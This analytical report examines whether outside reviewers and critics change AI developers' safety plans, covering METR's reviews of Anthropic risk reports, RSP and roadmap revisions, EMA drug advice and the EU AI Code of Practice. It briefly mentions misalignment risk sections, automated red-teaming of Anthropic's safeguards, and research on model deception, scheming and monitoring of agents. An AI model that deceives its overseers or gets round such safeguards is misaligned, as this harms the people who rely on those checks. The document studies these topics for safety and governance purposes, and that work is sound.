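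METR was harsher about Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026. One section of the report argued, mainly from the same survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest answer employees could give on the central question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Five employees had at first given a more worrying answer, and Anthropic had contacted them individually to clarify. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

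METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion too if it had relied on the report alone, but its own tests and months of public use had persuaded it that the risk was very low. METR removed one significant and one minor issue from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey. It kept its objections to the survey's design and its more important point that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it automated research completely.

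METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than those about wording or evidence, because companies tie their safeguards to such thresholds.

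According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR published the review alongside an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

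METR also gained more freedom to publish during these reviews. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic could veto a review, and METR wrote that it wanted to limit this power to removing confidential details. By November, Anthropic could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the METR employees now working inside Anthropic can also publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. METR got the limit it had asked for, but it may not have caused the change. Anthropic linked the new access to its public commitment of September 2026 and to an accord that it and other companies had signed at the White House.

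### Advice on method and advice on goals

Developers seem to take advice on method more readily than advice on goals. OpenAI adopted most of the urgent suggestions for its gpt-oss experiments, and Anthropic rewrote many of the passages that METR found unclear, whereas Altman kept the strategy that Soares attacked. The same pattern appears within the gpt-oss review, where every suggestion went to the same company at the same time. OpenAI implemented 5 of METR's 7 suggestions on drawing out the model's abilities, but it would not publish its criteria for High, which bear most directly on how much danger is acceptable.

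However, the comparison is unfair to advice on goals. OpenAI had invited advice on method and excluded most other kinds, so the gpt-oss review cannot show how OpenAI would have responded to a recommendation to delay the model. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in every review, so Anthropic never had to respond to a finding that the risk was too high. Some disagreements were also easier to settle than others. Anthropic could check its survey records and see that one employee had not answered the question. Soares and Altman disagreed about how AI would develop over many years, and neither could have proved the other wrong while the post was being edited.

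The burden the advice would place on the company explains the results at least as well. Altman accepted a comment about goals that required only a sentence with no number in it. Anthropic did not follow some advice on method that required new research, and it did not restore an assumption that would have restricted its later use of the assessment. This explanation has exceptions too. OpenAI did the real work of rerunning all the models on the corrected ProtocolQA, perhaps because an error in that test could have led it to misclassify the model.

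To distinguish between the two explanations, a developer would have to give the same reviewers one draft, invite comments on its methods and its goals equally, and write down what it would have to spend or give up for each suggestion before deciding whether to adopt it.

### What three published cases can prove

In the three cases, outsiders commented on a post about strategy, a set of experiments and assessments of existing models. None of the cases involved a safety framework or a roadmap, and a company may respond differently when the draft contains promises about its future conduct.

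Three cases are also a very small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all private consultations by AI developers, they would not rule out that most consultations change nothing. If only 37% of consultations changed anything, three chosen at random would all show a change about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). And the cases are less independent than this calculation assumes, because METR was a reviewer in two of them and OpenAI was the developer in two.

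The companies had a large say in which exchanges took place and which became public, so these exchanges are not a random sample either. Altman chose his reviewers and kept some of his draft private. OpenAI had to approve METR's account, and Anthropic could have blocked most of METR's reviews. When the blogger thezvi discussed the August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's trustees had not used their own power to request an outside review of it.

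This selection probably favours exchanges that make the developer look responsive, since a consultation in which the company ignored every comment might never become public. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the verdict that the company's evidence was inadequate, although METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in the same review.

But some influence is also missing from the record. A few METR employees commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's first sabotage report before the official review began, and the published tally of issues excludes any changes they prompted. The other nine people Altman thanked may have changed his post more than Soares did, or persuaded him to leave out something worse.

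## At which stage can outside input still change a plan?

A safety plan normally goes through five stages. Someone frames the problem, the company chooses among possible answers, people comment on a draft, reviewers examine the approved text, and the company revises it after trying to follow it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the best-documented case. Outsiders did much to shape its basic design, but the later changes traceable to outsiders are small. Anthropic abandoned a central part of that design in February 2026, but the man who led that revision had joined the company by then.

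### Framing the problem

Outside advice is easiest for a company to act on while it is still working out what kind of plan it needs. It has not yet built safeguards around one approach or made any public promises, so an outsider can still propose a completely different one. The idea of a responsible scaling policy reached the companies at this stage. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, writes that he developed the idea with METR and pitched it in 2023.

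METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and when it would stop deploying or improving its models until those protections were sufficient. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could agree to stop if tests found a specified danger. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

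Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR (then called ARC Evals) published its article, so the article cannot have influenced the policy. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* also notes this order. Any influence came through earlier private conversations. METR mentions consulting "several parties", but neither METR nor Karnofsky records which parts of Anthropic's policy came out of these conversations.

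The idea then spread widely. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks and says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Commenting on one company's finished draft could not have had that much effect.

Karnofsky, however, was connected to Anthropic. A commenter on his post points out that he stands to gain through his wife if the company goes public. Anthropic's current rules would bar someone with that interest from reviewing its risk reports. His success in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that an unconnected researcher with an equally good idea would have been taken as seriously.

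Outsiders also know least about a company's limits at this stage. Karnofsky recalls assuming that the companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would object to anything that wasn't. He and METR worked out the proposed safeguards by asking what would make the risk low. He already thought no company could protect its models from state-backed thieves if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he considered it useful to start by agreeing that such protection was desirable. The outsiders risked little by proposing this, but Anthropic later had to plan for safeguards it did not believe it could build in time.

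The choice of framing also affects which other ideas receive attention. Another comment on Karnofsky's post describes a debate from about 2023 among people worried about AI risk. Some wanted governments to slow AI down directly, for instance by limiting the computing power companies could use for training. Others preferred "if-then" commitments, in which a company agrees to act if its models become dangerous. The commenter, who belonged to the first group, guesses that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went to the second approach, which he considers a huge waste.

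Karnofsky replied that political support for slowing AI immediately had been even weaker, and that work on testing for dangerous capabilities began before the idea of if-then commitments. The 60% figure is only one participant's impression. But if that participant is even partly right, the outsiders who framed the problem also influenced what other outsiders stopped proposing, and a count of accepted comments would not include that effect.

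### Choosing among options

Once a company knows what kind of plan it wants, it still has to choose between versions of that plan. An outsider can change the plan at this stage without making the company break a published promise, but only if the outsider knows the choice is still open.

The third version of the RSP shows how hard it can be to know when outside input can still change a plan. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before it trained or released more dangerous models. Karnofsky began pushing for a rewrite in February 2025, a month after joining the company full-time, and led the work until version 3.0 came out a year later. He understood the next levels to require security that could withstand state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well need that protection within two years, and he saw no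 way to provide it in that time without something close to a pause. He also felt great pressure to judge that models were still below the thresholds, because the opposite finding would have had such serious consequences.

Williams and Freund reduce Anthropic's choice to three options. It could keep its promise and pause when necessary, keep the promise but use an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. Karnofsky discusses two more: holding the new policy back until Anthropic needed the escape clause, and publishing the new roadmap and risk reports while keeping the old promises. He rejected these because staff would have had two conflicting sets of priorities. He also feared that a last-minute change would teach other developers to discard their own promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

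These are serious reasons, and developers rarely discuss their discarded options publicly at such length. But he published them on the same day as the new policy, so outsiders without private access could judge the choice but no longer influence it.

Anthropic publicly left one smaller choice open. Its first roadmap, published with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, included a goal to begin "moonshot" security projects by 1 April. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of old roadmap text, lists the candidates, which included the mock research environment described earlier, a study of whether hardware that shields data during processing could cover all of model development, and an assessment of AI tools for finding and repairing security flaws. By 2 April the company had chosen the mock environment and a way to verify which model had produced an output.

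An outside security expert therefore had about five weeks to argue for one of the candidates, and Karnofsky had said in his post that he welcomed feedback on the roadmap. The public record does not show whether anyone tried. Five weeks is long enough to write a letter but probably too short to study carefully which project would reduce the most risk.

### Commenting on a draft

Once a plan has been drafted, outsiders can easily get its wording changed but will find it hard to change its structure. By then the drafters have usually obtained agreement from several parts of the company, and a different structure would mean starting again. Karnofsky calls the move to version 3.0 "a very long and effortful process", even though he was working on it from inside.

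His long post mentions comments on drafts only once. He says he received private feedback on previews of the policy and related materials, and that many of the questions were about communication. People worried that the way Anthropic presented the change would give a particular audience the wrong message. He answers that any presentation would have misled somebody. He does not say who these commenters were, whether they worked outside Anthropic, or whether their feedback changed the text.

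Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarises a report in TIME, states that Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, reviewed an early draft of the revised policy. He had also helped METR frame the original idea in 2023, so he saw the policy at two stages. Painter told TIME that the revision signalled that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode", because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. This is his interpretation of the revision, and it doesn't show whether he had asked for anything different.

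METR originally proposed that developers give third parties opportunities to criticise their policies, and that they not change those policies in a rushed or opaque way. Anthropic did not rush version 3.0, which took a year, but the public could not follow the work.

Comments on draft risk reports can have more effect, as METR's exchanges with Anthropic showed, though even there Anthropic mostly changed the wording.

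### Reviewing an approved text

The most formal outside review normally comes after the company has made its decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), trusted outsiders usually see a risk report as a draft, but the board and the trustees receive it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Formal external reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trustees, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

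A trusted outsider who comments on the draft can therefore influence the decision, although the policy does not guarantee that person independence or the right to publish. A formal reviewer has both, but usually becomes involved after the decision. If such a reviewer found a serious fault, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to reverse their decision, possibly when customers are already using the model.

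When Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trustees must approve the report themselves. They could wait for the outside review before approving it, but the policy does not require them to. Anthropic says it will try to work toward completing external reviews before the board and the trustees consider a report, and that it may make this a requirement later.

Another rule makes an early review difficult. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date", and the company must publish it within 30 days of that date. To have the review before the deadline, Anthropic would have to send reviewers a draft by the coverage date or give them less than the full 30 days to review it. In its trial reviews with METR, Anthropic shared drafts early enough to revise them, so it has sometimes done more than the policy requires.

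Even a late review can improve the next report. This helps most with faults that would otherwise recur, such as a badly designed survey, and less when the reviewer thinks the company should not have released a particular model.

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic was reluctant to require external review sooner because a reviewer would have access to secret information and a reputation for independence, making it hard for the company to answer an unreasonable criticism in public. He adds that suitable reviewers are scarce, and that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them, which creates conflicts of interest. But he admits that review should ideally become compulsory at a somewhat lower capability level, and that the current level stands partly because the team ran out of time to refine it.

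The roadmap receives less outside scrutiny than the risk reports because the RSP requires no external review of it. Outside reviewers consider it only indirectly, through the risk reports. Each report must describe changes to the roadmap and any goals Anthropic failed to meet, and a full external review covers every section of the report. A reviewer could therefore dispute the company's account of a missed goal, or recommend a better goal as a way to reduce risk. However, the policy does not specifically require reviewers to assess whether Anthropic chose the right goals.

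### Revising after experience

A developer's experience can lead it to reconsider a question when outside comments did not. In the same discussion under Karnofsky's post, the critic who had wanted direct regulation says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees, online and at events, that they could not make the company secure against state-backed hackers. By his account, nearly all of them dismissed this and told him to defer to Anthropic's security chief. Anthropic then moved that level of security from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry in Version 3.0.

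He had apparently been right about the difficulty, but nothing suggests that his warnings caused the change. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 instead cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest level of security not currently possible. It also cites slow government action on AI safety and tests that often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Karnofsky also mentions the company's own attempts to prepare for the next safety level. The objection had little effect while the problem was years away, and Anthropic adopted the same view once it had to plan for the problem.

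A revision this late causes problems because people have relied on the earlier text. The critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and another commenter says people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression. But he notes that the policy always allowed revisions, and says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

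Smaller revisions are much easier. Anthropic issued four between 2 April and 8 July 2026, roughly four to six weeks apart. GovAI had published its critique before the first, so readers can compare what Williams and Freund wanted with what the company later did.

| Concern or suggestion | What Anthropic had done by version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Without a promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks | Version 3.1 stated that the company might pause in cases its commitments do not cover, but did not promise to |
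| Independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances | Version 3.2 let the trustees request a review and approve the reviewers; the automatic trigger stayed narrow |
| Anthropic decides what to redact | It still decides, but version 3.4 requires it to disclose each redaction at a high level |
| It could commit to minimum staffing or spending for roadmap goals | No such commitment |
| It could require the board's approval before deploying models above a set capability level | No such requirement |
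| It should push harder for regulation | The RSP contains no new commitment; in October the roadmap gained two policy goals |

Anthropic moved towards its critics mainly on procedure, and its risk report had already met the new rule about redactions. None of the four revisions included the suggestions that would have committed money or restricted deployment. The procedural changes are also poor evidence that the critics influenced Anthropic, because Anthropic does not say in its change log why it gave the trustees new powers, and other people may have asked for the same thing. Karnofsky had already said on the day version 3.0 appeared that a version 3.1 might refine the rules on external review.

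Williams and Freund also changed their own minds about version 3.0, moving from a rather negative first reaction to a more positive view as they studied it. They concluded that an honest account of Anthropic's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. Anthropic then had less reason to make changes that would take a lot of work for critics who now supported the revision on balance.

A risk report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post noticed that nothing obliged the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to follow that conclusion, and version 3.4 still doesn't oblige them to. Anthropic could add this requirement in one sentence, but it might one day prevent the company from releasing a model.

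Some revisions that seem technical can greatly affect outsiders. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research after what Anthropic calls "further issues that have come up in discussion", but Anthropic does not say who took part. The company wanted to clarify what would happen if AI greatly accelerated research while something else slowed it down. For example, a chip shortage might halve the pace of progress and automated research might double it again, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that its models would not have crossed the threshold in that case. The compulsory external review depends on the same threshold, so Anthropic would not have to commission one.

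### Why Anthropic changed its roadmap

The roadmap is easier to change than the RSP, and Anthropic publishes a log of changes to it. The twelve entries from 2 April to 19 October 2026 fall into five groups, based on what happened and the reason given.

| Change | Entries | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completed, or broadly completed | 5 | The work had met the target |
| Goal dropped or retired | 2 | Other internal processes would be enough (data retention); a check had found nothing new and the company was rethinking its goals (alignment) |
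| Deadline postponed | 1 | Other security work was more valuable for the time being |
| Text clarified or corrected | 2 | Unclear language; a wrong date |
| Goals added | 2 | Anthropic was building more of its own data centres (security); no reason in the log (policy) |

None of the twelve entries in the log gives outside comment as a reason. Outside comments may still have influenced the changes, because Anthropic does not have to name its advisers, and a decision it describes as its own may have begun with someone else's suggestion. The log also covers only changes the company made, so a reader cannot tell which proposals Anthropic received and turned down.

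Outsiders appear in one entry as a standard of comparison. Anthropic had aimed to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as the participants in its bug bounty. It tested an automated system on 8 questions from the bounty against 3 generations of safeguards. In the 24 comparisons, the system matched the best human submission once and beat it 23 times, and it took one or two days where the bounty had taken weeks or months. The participants' work helped show that Anthropic had met its goal, but the company had chosen both the goal and the test.

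An outside reviewer could question some of the entries. In July, Anthropic changed its deadline for publishing Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and called the change a clarification. The company had planned to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". It now has 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If it finished a new version on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 May, the old wording, read literally, would require publication by 1 April and the new wording by 30 July. The change may only express what the company had always meant, but it could also delay publication by months.

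Anthropic's alignment goal included thoroughly red-teaming its own alignment arguments, which means trying hard to prove them wrong. In the October entry on alignment, Anthropic reports that it did this less extensively than it had intended. It retired the whole goal in the same entry, 18 days after the target date. It gives reasons for doing so, and a check that repeatedly finds nothing may not be worth running. But Anthropic wrote the goal, graded its own work and decided to retire the goal, and the RSP did not require it to consult an outsider about any of this.

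The earliest deadlines left little time for outside influence. Anthropic set the first goals on 19 February and published them five days later, with two due on 1 April. A critic who thought these were the wrong goals could hope to affect only what came after them.

### Does early input count most?

The RSP's history seems to support the common advice to get involved early. METR's framing influenced the policies of a dozen companies, while the published criticism of version 3.0 was followed mainly by procedural changes. However, people remember the early proposals that succeeded. The critics who wanted governments to limit computing power also made their case early, in about 2023, before most companies had a policy, but the companies did not take that approach.

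An early proposal may have a large effect if a company adopts it but only a small chance of being adopted. Suppose a proposal that reframes the problem is worth 50 times as much as a useful edit to a draft. If companies adopt 1 in 100 such proposals, the average proposal is worth 0.5 accepted edits. If they accept 40% of suggested edits, the average suggestion is worth 0.4. The early proposal is slightly better, but if companies adopted only 1 in 200, its average value would fall to 0.25 and commenting on drafts would be the better use of an adviser's time. Nobody has published the real adoption rates, and most early proposals probably leave no public trace.

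The effect of timing is also hard to separate from the effect of who is speaking. Karnofsky helped frame the policy as an outsider and, more than two years later, helped undo part of it as an employee. The critic of Anthropic's security plans spoke up well before the company revised them and, by his account, achieved nothing. If timing alone mattered, the critic should have influenced those plans more than Karnofsky did in 2025.

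The stages also repeat. When Anthropic found that its safety levels were not working, it reconsidered what kind of policy it needed. An outsider who had missed the 2023 discussions could in principle have influenced that decision, but most outsiders did not know the company was reconsidering.

Anthropic created a similar opening when it retired its alignment goal in October 2026, and this time outsiders could see it. The company kept only a plan to update Claude's public constitution in the alignment section of its roadmap, and said it was considering which goals would do most for alignment. A researcher could propose a better goal before the company had a draft to defend.

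## What difference does it make that the developer writes the first draft?

Nearly all AI safety frameworks and roadmaps are sponsor-drafted, meaning that the body that will pay for the plan and carry it out writes the first text. By writing first, the developer decides which topics the plan covers and sets the position that everyone else has to argue against, often relying on information that commenters lack. But it also knows its own systems better than anyone else does. Texts written by outsiders suggest that authorship matters, though a developer's power to reject those texts may matter more.

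### How a first draft steers the discussion

By choosing which topics a draft covers, a developer can settle some questions before anyone comments. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself met these criteria. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour and product use. Someone who thinks AI persuasion could do severe harm must therefore argue that the framework should cover it before discussing any threshold or safeguard.

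The draft also becomes the default proposal, and political scientists call the power to choose that proposal agenda control. Suppose a developer lets outsiders review 10% of its models. It would prefer 20%, the commenters would prefer 60%, and each side prefers options closer to its own figure. If the developer proposes 20% and the only alternative is to stay at 10%, the commenters support the proposal because 20% is closer to 60%. The developer gets the figure it wanted and can truthfully say that the commenters agreed.

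Now suppose the commenters write the draft, but the developer can still reject it. Rejecting it means staying at 10%, which is 10 points from the developer's ideal, so the developer will accept anything up to 30%, which is equally far away. The commenters therefore propose 30%. They gain 10 points by writing the draft, but they still end up 30 points short of what they wanted because the developer can refuse. Real consultations are less rigid because commenters can suggest amendments, though the developer decides whether to accept those too.

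A draft can also influence what commenters think is reasonable. In many experiments, people who saw a number before making an estimate tended to give an answer close to it, even when the number was arbitrary. Psychologists call this anchoring. Most of the experiments involved individuals guessing quantities, so they are only suggestive evidence of how specialists read a safety framework. Still, the comments on Anthropic's threshold for automated research fit the pattern, since they led the company to clarify "doubling the rate of progress" but not to change the factor of two. If the draft had used a factor of 1.5, the discussion might have stayed near that instead.

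Finally, commenters can challenge a default only if they know enough about it. In the gpt-oss review, METR could say that OpenAI's criteria for High were unclear, but it could not argue that a threshold was too high because it had not seen the internal thresholds.

### Why the developer may still be the right author

The best argument for having the developer write the first draft is that outsiders can easily ask for more than a company can deliver, as Anthropic found with some of the safeguards that followed from METR and Karnofsky's 2023 proposal. If the company's own security engineers had written the draft, the commitments might have been less ambitious but easier to keep.

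The developer holds most of the evidence, such as test results on unreleased models and records of attempted misuse. An outside author would have to ask for it before starting, and might not know what to ask for. The developer's staff also have to carry out the plan, and they are more likely to understand a rule they helped write and to notice when two rules conflict.

These arguments support letting the developer write the first draft, but not letting it decide alone which criticisms to accept. Knowing what is feasible also gives the developer an advantage in negotiation, because it can claim that an expensive safeguard is impossible. How much this advantage matters depends on whether anyone else has enough knowledge and authority to correct the draft.

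### Drug companies and the European Medicines Agency

Drug regulation has long had a way to correct companies' drafts. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, has offered companies scientific advice since 1996, according to *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA*. Companies do not have to ask for the advice or follow it.

*Preclinical Development of Cell-Based Products* explains that the company still writes first, submitting questions with arguments for the answers it prefers, and the agency's experts reply in writing. The company may ask only whether the experts agree that its evidence is sufficient, but it must give them enough information to make a recommendation and show how that information relates to the product it plans to sell. An AI developer has no such obligation to the people who comment on its safety framework.

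ACE Pharmaceuticals used this procedure when it wanted to test the drug allopurinol in newborn babies with brain injury from a lack of oxygen. According to the trial's published protocol, *Effect of allopurinol in addition to hypothermia treatment in neonates*, the company asked the agency for advice in November 2015, including on its plan for deferred consent. It received an answer about six months later, in May 2016, and the trial's steering committee then incorporated the relevant points into the protocol. By comparison, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times in about three months in 2026.

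The main evidence on results is an analysis by Hofer and colleagues, summarised in *Improving Interactions Between Health Technology Assessment Bodies and Regulatory Agencies*. From 2008 to 2012, 85% of the applications whose sponsors had received and followed early advice won marketing authorisation, compared with 41% of those that "did not". It is unclear from the summary whether the second group includes companies that never asked for advice.

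This does not prove that the advice caused the difference, because companies chose whether to follow it. Better-run companies may both listen to regulators and develop better drugs. Some may also have counted as following the advice because they kept an original plan that the agency had liked.

If advice had no effect, the companies that followed it would need to have had much stronger applications than the others to explain the whole gap. As a hypothetical example, suppose strong applications succeed 95% of the time and weak ones 35% of the time, with or without advice. If 83% of the companies that followed advice had strong applications but only 10% of the others did, the approval rates would be 85% and 41%. A difference that large between the two groups is possible, but it seems more likely that the advice explains part of the gap.

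The advice may have worked partly by showing companies what the agency wanted. The same agency assesses the later application, so a company that ignores the advice can expect the same objection when far more money is at stake. The agency does not promise to approve companies that follow its advice. *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* notes that the advice concerns the plan for future studies, and that the agency judges the resulting data only when the company applies for authorisation.

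Outside advisers to AI developers can usually criticise a developer's work but not withhold approval. METR, for example, can criticise Anthropic's evidence in detail, but Anthropic does not need METR's permission to release a model. The drug figures therefore support the claim that experts can correct a sponsor's draft when the sponsor will later need their approval, but they are much weaker evidence about advice that a company can ignore without consequence.

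### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union had independent experts write the first draft of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies that provide such models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the group on technical risk mitigation, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

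The process for drafting the EU's code of practice was far larger than any developer's consultation on a safety framework. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including AI companies, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders. The chairs then published three drafts, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned.

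| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Starting text, organised into goals, measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | New structure of objectives, commitments and measures; first examples of performance indicators; a split between mandatory and optional risks |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments, 16 of them only for the most advanced models; large-scale discrimination moved to the optional risks; softer copyright duties |
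| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | External evaluation still mandatory; clarified copyright wording; a new duty for open-source models |

Participants had real opportunities to comment. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records 354 written submissions on the first draft, as well as discussions in the working groups. But the chairs allowed only two weeks for written comments.

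Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued that the large AI companies had much better access than everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* bases this claim on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The AI Office invited model providers to workshops with the chairs that some 350 other organisations could not attend. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invited providers. In the meetings open to them, the other organisations submitted questions through an online tool and voted for one another's, but the campaigners say they could not comment during the meeting or unmute themselves.

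The difference in access mattered more because of its timing. The first provider workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the Commission's timetable lists a fourth round for late March 2025. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from Article 19, a human rights organisation, recalled officials saying that only minor changes were still possible.

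The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson said that nobody received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own page. According to the page, providers were invited to dedicated workshops in addition to the general meetings because the Code is mainly addressed to them. The Commission would have had a better defence if it had argued that the companies needed extra access because they had to carry out the Code, which is the usual argument for sponsor drafting.

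The Commission had also promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them. Without the minutes, other participants could not identify or answer the arguments the chairs had heard.

The most specific example of company influence concerns discrimination. In the second draft, the independent drafters introduced two lists, one of risks that companies must assess and another of risks they might consider. This gave companies something new to lobby about. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged on the second list, and the drafters moved it there in the third draft. In that draft they also replaced "copyright due diligence" on outside datasets with reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

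These changes match what the companies wanted, but that does not show that their lobbying caused the changes. The chairs may have found the companies' arguments convincing, or believed that the AI Act did not support the stricter wording. Some of the people who had written the law disagreed with that reading. According to ANSA (2025), members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed.

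The campaigners also questioned who was handling the comments. The Commission had hired three consultancies to support the process, and insiders said their work included summarising written submissions for the drafters. All three had ties to large AI companies. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But anyone who condenses hundreds of submissions decides which points the drafters notice, and so has some control over the agenda.

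The companies did not get everything they wanted. People involved in the process had reported that industry resisted external evaluation, and there had been talk of removing it. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) found that the final Code made it mandatory, and Verfassungsblog (2025) called the provision controversial. By comparison, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. According to Freshfields, the final copyright chapter also added a requirement that documentation for open-source models warn users against infringing uses.

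The companies' strongest advantage was probably that they could refuse to sign. The Code is voluntary, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, so the drafters had to make enough concessions to get them to sign. But a company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the law in some other way, which takes extensive effort, according to Tech Policy Press. This resembles the model in which the commenters write the draft but the developer can reject it. Independent authors obtained a stronger rule on evaluation than Anthropic had adopted for itself, but they weakened other rules under pressure.

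A smaller consultation in California was more open about how it used comments. An expert working group published a draft report on AI policy in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with academia, business and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises the criticisms and explains how the group incorporated them. It doesn't attribute comments to individuals, so readers cannot compare how much each sector changed the report, but it is closer to a record of responses to comments than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published about its safety framework.

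### Which research priorities do outsiders choose?

Outsiders have also written lists of the safety research they think most important. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such list was written. Eight academics on a planning committee prepared a consultation draft and sent it to all participants of a conference in Singapore. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended in April 2025, and the organisers revised the draft several times after written and spoken feedback.

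The document divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Its scope is technical, so a participant who thought policy research mattered most could not add it. The process had some of the same limits as a company's consultation, even though no company wrote the draft.

The committee drew on earlier research agendas for the Singapore list, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and employees of all three companies took part in the conference. This was a sensible way to avoid missing something, but because the list is not independent of the companies, its agreement with a company's agenda is only weak evidence that both are right.

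Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made one large change to the structure in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They moved societal resilience out of the section on control, where it had been the last part, and made it a fourth main area. It covers preparing institutions and infrastructure for AI failures and misuse. They explain that a year of growing incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new edition also gives more attention to open-weight models and to models that recognise when they are being tested.

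For *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores.

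Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. The next four were tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and scheming (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70), and tests of hacking ability (19.13).

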